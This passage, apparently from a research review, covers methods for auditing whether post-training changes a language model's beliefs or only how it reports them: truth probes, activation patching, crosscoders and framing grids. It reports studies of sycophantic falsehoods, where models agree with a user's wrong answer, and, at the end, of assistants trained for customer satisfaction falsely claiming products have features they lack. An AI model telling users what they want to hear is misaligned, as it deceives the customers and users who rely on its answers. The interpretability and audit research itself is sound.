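Du and colleagues also recorded the last position, yet their probes transferred almost without loss. They chose the layer where truth was most strongly encoded, rather than the upper third, and put four solved examples in the prompt. Either choice could explain the difference. Their prompt also left the model about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so when it answers correctly, a probe may detect the coming word instead of the statement's truth. Laubrock's base models are a better test in this respect, since they answered "False" to almost every negated sentence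 while the probes sorted the sentences perfectly.

### What the wording alone gives away

A probe's score only means something in comparison with what a classifier can achieve without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor. He computed it for several well-known probing studies by training classifiers on the text alone, mostly on short sequences of letters or words. He then expressed the probe's score as a share of the remaining range:

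U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The statements about cities come from one of these studies, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The floor was near chance within most of its sets. But in the sets that compare two numbers, the wording alone predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's high accuracy there is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Transfer between topics was more convincing, because wording can't explain the probes' accuracy. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 0.97, which gives U = 0.94. With training on plain and negated sentences about cities and testing on negated translations, the floor was 0.50 and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

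Information about the words can explain most of the authorship results. On the chat messages, a classifier based on word frequencies had a sensitivity of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for Laubrock's probes. Such probes would work even on a model that merely passes along information about the words, so finding authorship "represented" in a model is unsurprising.

Both versions get the same text, so they have the same floor, and a difference between their probe scores must come from the models. But an unchanged score near the floor is not evidence that the beliefs stayed the same. The auditor should compute the floor separately for each test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15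 to 0.20 in AUC. On an independent set, the margin was only 0.03 in one model.

Shuffling the labels exposes a different error, in which information about the test texts leaks into training. Laubrock assigned the labels "human" and "AI" at random among texts from the same source and repeated the whole procedure. The average AUC fell to 0.50, and a higher value would have meant there was a leak. A probe that relies entirely on wording will also pass this check, because shuffling removes any link between labels and wording too.

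The choice of layer can also inflate a score. A model with 32 layers gives the auditor 32 chances to find a good result, and choosing the best layer separately for each version can create or hide a difference between them. Laubrock fixed the layer in advance for his main comparisons. Tsatsos chose it using only the training prompts, and his choice for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts he held out. An auditor can use either method, but should use the same layer in both versions and report the results for all the other layers.

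### Likelihood, common opinion and context

A probe may also track how likely a sentence is to appear in text, or how coherent it is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges this about its own probes. True statements about well-known cities are more common in writing than false ones. To separate likelihood from truth, the auditor can include popular misconceptions, such as the one about chameleons, and true statements that hardly anyone would write, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The auditor can also compute each sentence's probability in both versions and check how well probability alone separates true statements from false ones. If it does nearly as well as the probe, a higher probe score after post-training may only mean that the model now assigns the sentence a higher probability.

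Some probes are trained without labels, by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the criticism of this approach. For any such probe, an arbitrary other probe meets the requirement equally well, and the method may find what most people believe, or what a person in the text believes. There is little reason to take this risk in an audit that has an answer key to supply labels.

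Schouten and colleagues tested how the text before a statement affects probe scores. They first used a relevant premise, for example that New York lies in the northern hemisphere before a claim about when its days are shortest. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, which should have had no effect. In Llama 2 7B, when the probes had been trained on science questions without premises, the irrelevant text often moved their scores about as much as the relevant premise did. When the probes had been trained with premises, the effect of irrelevant text was still between half and two thirds as large.

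They also compared the base version of OLMo 7B with its instruction-tuned version. Whether the prompt had called the premise correct or incorrect had a larger effect in the later layers of the tuned version. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. The same opening sentence could then shift the two versions' scores by different amounts, and the difference could look like drift. An auditor can test for this by scoring each claim alone and again after several unrelated sentences. If the versions differ by less than the scores vary across these contexts, the difference is not worth reporting.

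### From raw text to the chat template

The chat template is also context, and normally only the post-trained version receives it. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chat formatting shifts the overall level of probe scores. A probe trained on raw text can therefore put most chat-formatted statements on the wrong side of its threshold, even though it still ranks them correctly.

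The check requires three sets of states: the base version with raw text, the post-trained version with raw text, and the post-trained version with its template. The auditor trains the probe on the first set and computes AUC on all three. If AUC stays the same and only the average moves, rescaling is enough. If AUC drops only inside the template, the formatting caused the drop, and the auditor needs a probe trained on statements inside the template before drawing any conclusions about beliefs. If AUC already drops with raw text, post-training itself has changed the states. Tsatsos ran the instruction-tuned models on raw prompts only, so his results don't show the template's effect.

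For rescaling, the role-playing study set the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1, separately for each model:

calibrated score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

Suppose that with raw text, false controls average −2, true controls average +2, and a claim scores −1. If the template adds 3 to every score, the claim rises to +2 and a threshold at zero would count it as true. Its calibrated score is 0.25 in both cases, because the control averages also rise by 3. The auditor can also use calibrated scores to compare a single claim across versions, using matched control statements and averaging over several wordings of the claim.

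### Directions that turn without losing their use

Probes transfer between versions because the versions share a history. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) probed individual attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. They scored each head by how well its probe could tell whether an answer was faithful to the material the model had been given. The heads' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 between a language model and two descendants that also process images, even with different test data for each model. The correlation with an unrelated model was below 0.1.

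Further training can still rotate a direction in a model's activations. Tsatsos compared four base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions and with versions fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the base models' probes, which had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed in AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027 when he applied them to the new versions.

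If the two groups of states formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. Tsatsos used this rule to predict 82 to 86 percent for the versions trained on reasoning, and measured 88 to 98 percent. He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt began with "How". The controls rotated by similar amounts in these versions, so a 30-degree rotation is not evidence that the concept itself has changed.

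An example with two numbers shows how an angle can exaggerate. Take one probe with weights (1, 1) and another with weights (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But if the first number has a variance of 100 across statements and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, both probes depend almost entirely on the first number and rank the statements almost identically. A corrected cosine takes this into account:

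cos(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the states. In the example, the corrected cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested both measures on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose states have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. The corrected cosine between two probes explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent.

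For the role-playing study, researchers deliberately trained one model to be broadly harmful. Its truth direction rotated further, to a cosine of only about 0.58 with the original, or about 55 degrees. The researchers therefore trained a separate probe for each version and compared calibrated scores. They also repeated the scoring with the original probe and found shifts at least as large, so the rotation did not produce their result.

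Where direct transfer fails, the auditor can try to translate one model's states into the other's first. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted a linear map between two models' states on unlabeled prompts and used it to carry over a direction that scores answers by correctness. Between base and instruction-tuned models, the carried direction achieved 93 to 101 percent of the gain from the target model's own direction on TruthfulQA, and 61 to 92 percent on a set of science questions. These results required fitting the map on prompts of the same kind as the test questions. In an audit, however, the auditor should not fit the map on the claims under test, because it could learn to translate a changed belief back into the old one.

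### Information the model does not use

A new probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answers. To apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the auditor can push the model's internal states along the truth direction, a technique called steering, and check whether its answers change accordingly.

Du and colleagues did this with each version's own direction and with the base model's. They measured how far the answers moved towards the opposite verdict, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. In the post-trained Llama, the effect for cities was 0.88 with the model's own direction and 0.90 with the base model's, and the two differed by no more than 0.04 on any topic. The base model's direction therefore still affects the model's true-or-false verdicts after post-training.

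Laubrock's results for the negated sentences were less uniform. After fine-tuning, pushing the state at the last position along the truth direction moved the answers the right way, by 0.36 nats in Apertus and 1.07 in OLMo 2, more than pushing it along control directions did. The same push had no reliable effect in the two base models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning connected the answer to information already in the model, though Laubrock treats it as a consistency check, not independent proof.

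It is also easier to steer a model's verdict on whether a statement is true than to change what the model recalls. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along a direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions fell slightly, by 0.07 nats on average. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised that preference by 0.05 nats. The most general truth direction may be good for detecting truth even if the model doesn't rely on it to answer questions.

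### More than one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues set out to explain why some probes work on almost every dataset and others fail on new ones. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic falsehoods, which are wrong answers that a model gives to agree with the user.

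To collect such falsehoods, the researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions without context. They then repeated the questions, adding an invented user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a preferred answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its original answer. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth separated the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all kinds together did well, so a shared direction existed even though training on one kind had not found it.

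Post-training had widened this gap. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth, excluding ethics, detected sycophantic falsehoods with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the post-trained versions. The directions had also moved apart, and Qwen models gave similar results. Du and colleagues' finding that post-training preserves the truth direction therefore holds for plain factual statements, but not for every situation in which a model says something false.

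Suppose a post-trained model agrees with a user that chameleons change color for camouflage, and a probe trained on sentences about cities doesn't flag the answer as false. The model may have come to believe the claim, or it may represent falsehoods told to please someone in a way the probe no longer detects. An auditor could easily confuse the two. Testing the claim as a plain statement, with no user or opinion in the prompt, distinguishes them better than a more accurate probe for cities would.

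There is also more than one direction to check. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all kinds of statement, removed its direction from the states and trained another. They found five directions, at right angles to each other, that worked across the different kinds. After removing these and others that only some kinds shared, they still found directions that worked for one kind alone. Transferring a probe from the pretrained to the post-trained version therefore tests only one direction. If the probe still works, other directions may have changed, and if it fails, a new probe may find another direction that works. The auditor should therefore train several probes, each on a different kind of statement, plus one on all kinds together, and compare the claim's calibrated score on each probe between the two versions. If only one score changes, it is more likely that the direction changed than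 that the belief did.

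## Locating the change by exchanging internal states

A probe only reads a model's internal states, so it can't show that the answers depend on the information it finds. To test that, the auditor has to change the states and see whether the answers change.

Steering changes a model's internal states along a single direction, which the auditor must choose beforehand. With two checkpoints of the same model, the auditor can instead, without a probe, copy internal states from one version into the other and check whether the second version then gives the first version's answers.

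### Activation patching and model stitching

Activation patching replaces chosen states of one checkpoint, the recipient, with those of another, the donor. Laubrock used it on the negated sentences as follows:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same prompts and compute the sensitivity (d') of their answers. If the two scores are close, there is nothing to locate.
2. Store the donor's states after a chosen layer, at every position of the prompt.
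3. Run the recipient up to that layer, replace its states at one group of positions with the donor's, and let its remaining layers compute the answer.
4. Do this separately for the words before the statement, the statement itself, the words after it, the last position alone, and all positions together.
5. Repeat at other layers, then exchange the roles of donor and recipient.

The result is the share of the difference that the exchange transferred:

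share = (d' of patched recipient − d' of recipient) / (d' of donor − d' of recipient)

On 100 pairs of negated sentences, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the version after supervised fine-tuning scored 3.09. Replacing the base model's states for the statement after layer 12 with those of the fine-tuned version raised the base model's score to 2.59. The exchange therefore transferred (2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34), or 82 percent, of the difference.

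Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. A hybrid might take its first 8 layers from the base model and the remaining 24 from the fine-tuned one. Since the state passes unchanged from the lower layers to the upper ones, stitching is equivalent to patching every position at once, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation. Stitching quickly shows which layers matter, and patching also shows where in the prompt they matter.

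Exchanging states only makes sense if both checkpoints use them in roughly the same way. Laubrock first compared the states with linear CKA, a measure that equals 1 if two sets of states have the same arrangement, even if one set is rotated. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the text positions but as low as 0.44 at the answer position. The high values are weak evidence on their own, because CKA is inflated when there are far fewer texts (238) than numbers per state (about 4,000).

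He then checked that the hybrids still produced fluent text by measuring their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. A broken model has a very high perplexity. The Apertus hybrids stayed between 6.0 and 6.7, and the OLMo 2 hybrids between 8.2 and 9.4. In 15 of 16 cases, hybrids that took no layers, or all layers, from the other checkpoint also scored within 0.05 of the matching parent, which makes a programming error unlikely.

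The last check uses the statements on diverse facts, a control task that post-training did not affect. No hybrid fell more than 0.08 outside the range of its two parents. If stitching damaged judgments in general, the damage should have shown up here.

### Where the two versions hold facts

Researchers also patch within a single model to find where it holds a fact. Du and colleagues used their matched pairs of true and false statements, such as one that places Paris in France and one that places Seattle there. They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one internal state with its counterpart from the true statement, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and position and averaged over all pairs to map the influence of each state in each version of the model. The influential states were at the city name, the country name and the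 last token of the prompt.

The maps of the base and post-trained versions were nearly identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, their correlations ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 over seven sets of statements, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data. The results for Mistral 7B were similar except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. The fine-tuned Mistral gave "TRUE" a probability of 78 percent even for false statements, so almost any patch seemed to work.

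These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Much of the agreement therefore comes from places that are zero in both maps, and single values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are also averages, so they would not show a change in a single fact, such as the location of Bokaro.

Du and colleagues then patched internal states from each version of the model into the other. States from the base model almost always shifted the post-trained model's answer, but states from the post-trained model often failed to shift the base model's. The researchers based this comparison on heat maps and gave no success rate, so the size of the asymmetry is unclear.

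The asymmetry suggests that post-training did not overwrite the base model's format for facts, because the post-trained model's upper layers can still use it. It also suggests that post-training added something the base model's upper layers can't use, which Du and colleagues call new knowledge representations. But a new format for an old fact would have the same effect as a new fact, so a failed transfer into the base model is poor evidence of belief drift. The auditor can test for a format change with control statements that both versions judge alike. If these also fail to transfer, the format is the more likely cause.

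### Where fine-tuning repaired the negated sentences

For the negated sentences, the stitching results suggested that the repair occurred in the middle of the network. With 8 base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above, Apertus still scored 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in this test. It scored 1.33 with 12 base layers and −0.94 with 16, about the same as the base model. In OLMo 2, the repair also remained with 8 base layers and disappeared with 16.

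Patching showed where in the prompt the repair was. The table gives the shares that states from the post-trained version transferred to the base model:

| Model | Layers in total | Highest share from the statement's states | Share from the states after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% (layer 12) | 37% at layer 12, 97% at layer 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% (layer 14) | 46% at layer 6, 96% at layer 10 |
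| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% (layer 12) | 9% at layer 16, 100% from layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% (layer 11) | 75% at layer 17, 97% at layer 20 |

From about the middle of the network onward, exchanging only the states after the statement produced the whole repair in all four models. The text at these positions was just the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, exchanging the states at the statement itself produced most of the repair around layer 12, but in Apertus it never produced more than 23 percent. In Gemma 3 12B, exchanging the states at the question before the statement produced 90 percent at layer 16. The Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models rarely answer "True" or "False".

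Laubrock then put the statement before the question, so that the model processed "The city of Bokaro is not in China" before the task appeared. In OLMo 2, the statement's states still transferred 75 percent of the repair at layer 12, but in Apertus they transferred none at any layer.

The change in Apertus was close to a change in the readout alone, meaning the last step that turns a finished verdict into an answer, because most of the repair arose at the positions that form the answer. That description is too simple for OLMo 2, where fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers handled the new encoding correctly when given it. The base model already placed Bokaro in India, so this still isn't belief drift about geography. An auditor could describe it as an unchanged belief about the city and a changed encoding of the word "not".

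Transfer in the other direction is harder to interpret. In Gemma 3 4B, patching in the base model's states for the statement at layer 11 lowered the post-trained model's score from 3.42 to 0.09. The patch may have transferred the base model's poor encoding or simply disrupted the computation, since almost any damage can remove an ability. Patches that improve the recipient are better evidence because damage would rarely create an ability.

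The authorship judgments, which post-training mostly made worse, depended on earlier layers. On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored +0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after fine-tuning. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the upper 24 from the fine-tuned one scored +0.59, which suggests that fine-tuning altered more than the final steps. In OLMo 2, exchanging the states of the text itself made no difference at any layer. In Apertus, using the fine-tuned version's text states at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22 to 46 percent of the decline, but using them from layer 14 onward transferred none.

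### Setting the direction with 2,000 examples

Patching can locate a change but can't say which training data caused it. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model himself. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original fine-tuning data. Four of the five conditions added 1,994 short judgments of German news texts, written either by journalists or by other language models:

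- the authorship question with correct labels
- the authorship question with labels that followed a stereotype, calling the more formal texts AI-written whoever had written them
- the authorship question with random labels
- a different question in the same layout, about the topic of the text

The fifth condition added nothing. The values are sensitivities, averaged over three runs per condition:

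| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels improved accuracy on news and textbook texts but lowered it below chance on chat messages. Practice with the question doesn't explain this, because the model got the same practice with random labels. Practice with yes-or-no judgments of texts doesn't explain it either, because the topic question also provided that. If the model instead learned which features identify AI-written news, its answers about the chats should depend on the same features.

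To test this message by message, Laubrock trained a probe in the base model to separate AI-written from human news, then applied it to the 300 chat messages. It tended to rank them in the wrong order (−0.44). The answers of the models trained with correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for models trained with random labels. Classifiers given only the words or letters of the texts predicted the answers less well, at 0.32 and 0.43. The training seems to have connected the answer to something the base model already represented about news.

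The internal states fit this account. At the positions of the text, probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last position, where the model answers, transferred probes lost 2.09 in sensitivity on the newspaper segments after training with correct labels and 0.86 after training with random labels, even though training with random labels hardly changed the answers to those texts. The amount of change in the states at the answer position is therefore a poor guide to how much the answers have changed.

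The results for chat messages show that an auditor can't rely on searching the training data for wrong labels. Such a search would have found none, yet the model misjudged chats after training. The experiment doesn't explain why OLMo 2's official fine-tuning lowered its scores on the newspaper and textbook texts to about −0.5. The condition with nothing added used 2 percent of the same conversations and barely changed the scores. Something in the other 98 percent may be responsible, or the official training may have had a stronger effect because it adjusted all of the model's weights.

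### Components that carry a user's opinion

Post-training can also strengthen something the base model already does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines how Llama 3.1 8B comes to accept a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice science question. The researchers took the output of one attention head from a run in which the user gave no opinion, put it into a run in which the user named a wrong option, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. For comparison, they repeated the test on prompts that contained no opinion but had two options' letters swapped, so that a different letter was correct.

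The heads that mattered in both tests are in layer 17 and above, and they retrieve whichever answer the model gives. Other heads, several layers earlier, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. On questions where the instruction-tuned version had always agreed with the user, patching the four strongest of these earlier heads cut agreement to 13.5 percent.

Both kinds of head already existed in the base model. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means patching a head fully restores the correct answer, the ten strongest retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the instruction-tuned one. The average for the opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116.

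That increase probably overstates the change. The researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest after post-training, which favors heads that happened to gain. A line fitted through all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an amplification of about a third. Some of the increase may also come from the chat template.

This is a plausible mechanism for a reporting change, in which the model retrieves answers as before but an opinion in the prompt has more influence on which one it retrieves. The study can't show that the model's knowledge stayed the same, because it kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion. If a changed answer disappears when the auditor leaves out the user's view, the opinion heads are a good place to start patching.

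### Searching for changes nobody listed

All of these methods need a list of claims to test. A crosscoder can suggest additions to the list. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to describe the internal states of both versions with one shared set of features, where a feature is a pattern that may correspond to a concept. For each token, the crosscoder receives the state of the base model and the state of the chat model at the same layer. It gives every feature j a strength fⱼ, which is zero for most features, and rebuilds both states from the same strengths:

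base state ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat state ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + constant

Each feature has two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If its base direction has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's state, and researchers call it chat-only. To guess what it stands for, they read the texts on which it is strongest.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only features in early crosscoders were false. Training had kept the number of active features low by charging a penalty for each one:

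penalty = fⱼ · (length of dⱼ(base) + length of dⱼ(chat))

A crosscoder can make a concept that both versions have look new in the chat model, for two reasons. First, if the concept is weak in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Second, the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature for the concept or a separate one for each version, so training does not favor the shared feature.

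To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and calculated the amount of it that would best help rebuild the base model's states. This amount should be close to zero for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, the early type of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test.

A newer type drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, about 100 per token in this experiment. Most of its chat-only features passed. They also affected the model's output. When the more chat-specific half of its top features was added to the base model's states and the result was passed to the chat model's upper layers, this closed half of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over the opening tokens of a response. Adding the less specific half closed 6 percent of the gap. One of the features is active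 when a user states something false, which would give an auditor a reason to test false claims with and without a user in the prompt.

The newer type can still overlook small changes, because training it to rebuild the states favors features common to both versions. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved most features for differences and trained them to predict the gap between the two states. They tested ten models that had each received narrow training with a known effect, and found a feature responsible for that effect in all ten, while earlier variants found one in at most six. One model had learned false claims about baking. Adding the recovered feature to the original model's states made that model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. When they compared two identical copies of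 a model, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to report differences that aren't there. Full post-training changes far more than this narrow training did, so a single false belief may be harder to find.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set aside features for each model in advance. In simulated data with known differences, this method found more of the real differences but usually produced more false positives. They consider that a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. I agree, as long as the auditor treats every feature as a hypothesis and tests it with statements and patching. They compared real models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, so it is less clear how well the method would work on two versions of one model.

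Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model activates in different situations, as Minder and colleagues point out. This matters for belief drift because a model that came to believe that Bokaro is in China might not need a new feature. Both versions would already have features for the city and for China.

### Hybrids that behave like neither parent

Some patched and stitched models behave unlike either checkpoint. On the textbook summaries, a hybrid with the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus and the upper layers of the base model scored −0.50, although the two checkpoints scored −0.04 and +0.43. A hybrid with only the first layer from the fine-tuned model scored +0.73. In total, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range between their two checkpoints.

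The control task showed no such effect, but the models judged its statements well. Their authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Base states could also have somewhat impaired the fine-tuned Apertus without lowering its score on negated sentences, which was at the maximum. A better control, which Laubrock did not run, would be a near-chance judgment that post-training had not changed. Until someone runs one, an auditor should distrust a result from a single hybrid and look for a trend across neighboring layers, in both directions of exchange.

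Even a clean result shows only where the two versions differ, not how the difference arises. By layer 16, the states at the positions after the statement contain information drawn from the statement in every lower layer. A patch there transfers all of it, wherever the model computed it. Exchanging the statement's states in all the lower layers at once would help separate what these later positions receive from what the model computes there, but Laubrock has not tried this yet. So far, the two versions of Apertus have been found to differ after the statement from about layer 10, but how fine-tuning taught the model to take account of "not" is still unknown.

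## Asking the same thing in other framings and personas

An auditor can also look for a reporting change without examining the model's internals, by raising the same claim in different settings. Whether Bokaro is in India doesn't depend on who is asking, whether the question comes in a chat or a letter, or which character answers it. If post-training changed the model's belief about Bokaro, the new answer should appear in all of these settings. If post-training changed only how the model reports, the answer should vary with the setting. For instance, the model might give the new answer when talking to a user but not when continuing an atlas entry.

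### A grid of framings

The grid covers eight framings of one claim:

| Framing | Text that both versions continue | Expected answer if the model places Bokaro in India |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Question: Which country is Bokaro in? Answer:" | India |
| Paraphrase | "On a map, you will find the city of Bokaro in" | India |
| Negation | "True or false: Bokaro is not in India. Answer:" | False |
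| Implied consequence | "True or false: Bokaro and Mumbai are in the same country. Answer:" | True |
| Bet or forecast | "I bet ten dollars that next year's atlas will list Bokaro under" | India |
| Advice to a user | "Dear customer, for your trip to Bokaro you will need a visa for" | India |
| Fiction | The first page of a novel set in a Chinese Bokaro, then "The people of Bokaro were proud to live in" | China |
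| Assigned persona | "A pupil who thinks Bokaro is in China fills in a quiz. Bokaro is in" | China |

Each text is part of a document that someone might have written, so a base model can continue it without an assistant role. The auditor gives the same texts to both versions and, as before, also tests the post-trained version inside its chat template. The base model's closest match to that template is a transcript in which a helpful AI answers questions. If the base model gives the post-trained model's new answer in that transcript, it could already answer that way as that character before post-training, which may only have made the character the default.

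Each framing needs its own control statements. If a version gets the location of Paris wrong in a letter to a customer, its answer about Bokaro in such a letter is weak evidence of what it believes. Bets need this check most, because Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' thresholds moved when a choice appeared as a bet.

In the novel and the pupil's quiz, "China" is the right continuation, and a model that wrote "India" would be ignoring the text. To find out what the model treats as fact, the auditor adds a sentence from outside the story, such as a publisher's note beginning "The real city of Bokaro is in". The model should now answer "India". If the base model does so but the post-trained one doesn't, post-training has made the model more likely to carry a story's claims over into statements about the real world. This is plausible because Schouten and colleagues found that earlier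 assertions affected truth probes more after instruction tuning.

The auditor then compares the two versions framing by framing. Suppose the claim is that chameleons change color mainly for camouflage, and the implied consequence is that a chameleon on a red cloth turns red. The invented values below are log-odds divided by the spread of the control statements:

| Framing | Base | Post-trained, if the belief drifted | Post-trained, if only the reporting changed |
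|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Implied consequence | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 1.1 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Advice to a user | 1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 |

The direct question gives −0.9 for both belief drift and a reporting change, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish them. With belief drift, the values fall by 1.6 to 2.1 in all four framings. With a reporting change, they fall by more than 2 in two framings and by 0.1 in the other two. The average fall for the reporting change is 1.1, which on its own would look like a moderate change of belief. An auditor should therefore publish the result for each framing and not just the mean.

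### A score for consistency

Some framings are logically connected, which allows a stricter test. A claim and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A consequence is true whenever the claim is, so it should be at least as probable as the claim. A simple score measures how far a model departs from these two rules:

negation gap = |P(claim) + P(negation) − 1|

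consequence gap = P(claim) − P(consequence), or 0 if this is negative

consistency = 1 − (negation gap + consequence gap) / 2

Here are invented probabilities of "True" for the two versions of a model:

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bokaro is not in India | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Bokaro and Mumbai are in the same country | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Negation gap | 0.30 | 0.04 |
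| Consequence gap | 0.14 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The probability for the direct statement rose from 0.80 in the base model to 0.90 in the post-trained model. This difference of 0.10 is too small to report as drift, because the base model's own answers differ by 0.30. It gave a probability of 0.80 to the direct statement that Bokaro is in India and 0.50 to the negation, which implies a probability of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 that Bokaro is in India.

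The consequence has to be one that would no longer hold if the belief changed. "Bokaro is in Asia" also follows from the claim, but it would still hold if the model's belief about Bokaro's location changed to China. The statement about Mumbai would become false in that case, as long as the model reliably places Mumbai in India.

An auditor who scored only the post-trained version could blame post-training for an inconsistency that the base model already had. This inconsistency can be large. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models called nearly every negated sentence false, so they would reject both "Bokaro is in China" and "Bokaro is not in China", giving a negation gap close to 1. For "Bokaro is in India" and its negation, the gap would be close to 0, because rejecting the negation happens to be correct. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap for China closes, although the model's answer about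 the city's location stays the same.

A high score doesn't show that a model is right or even that it has a view. A model that answers 0.5 to everything scores 1. So does a model that is confidently wrong, with 0.1 for the claim, 0.9 for the negation and 0.1 for the consequence.

Developers can also train for consistency directly by rewarding answers that fit together. In the example, the base model could reach a perfect score by changing its answer to the negation from 0.50 to 0.20 and its answer about Mumbai from 0.66 to 0.80, while keeping its answer to the direct statement at 0.80. The auditor should test relations that the training left out, to see whether it did more than coordinate a few kinds of answer. If the training covered negations, for instance, the auditor can check whether the model's travel advice also fits its answers better after training.

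### Telling customers what they want to hear

*Machine Bullshit* compares two of these framings, a direct question and advice to a user, in a simulated shop. The assistant's prompt listed three products with eight features each, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer asked for a product with a particular feature, such as a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The researchers varied whether this feature was present, absent or unspecified in the prompt's description of the cheapest product. A separate model then recorded what the assistant claimed in its reply.

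They compared the assistant before and after training it for customer satisfaction. The values for Llama 3 8B show how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the prompt said about the feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. False claims about absent features rose from 18.8 to 70.9 percent, and unsupported claims about unspecified ones rose from 22.3 to 79.1 percent.

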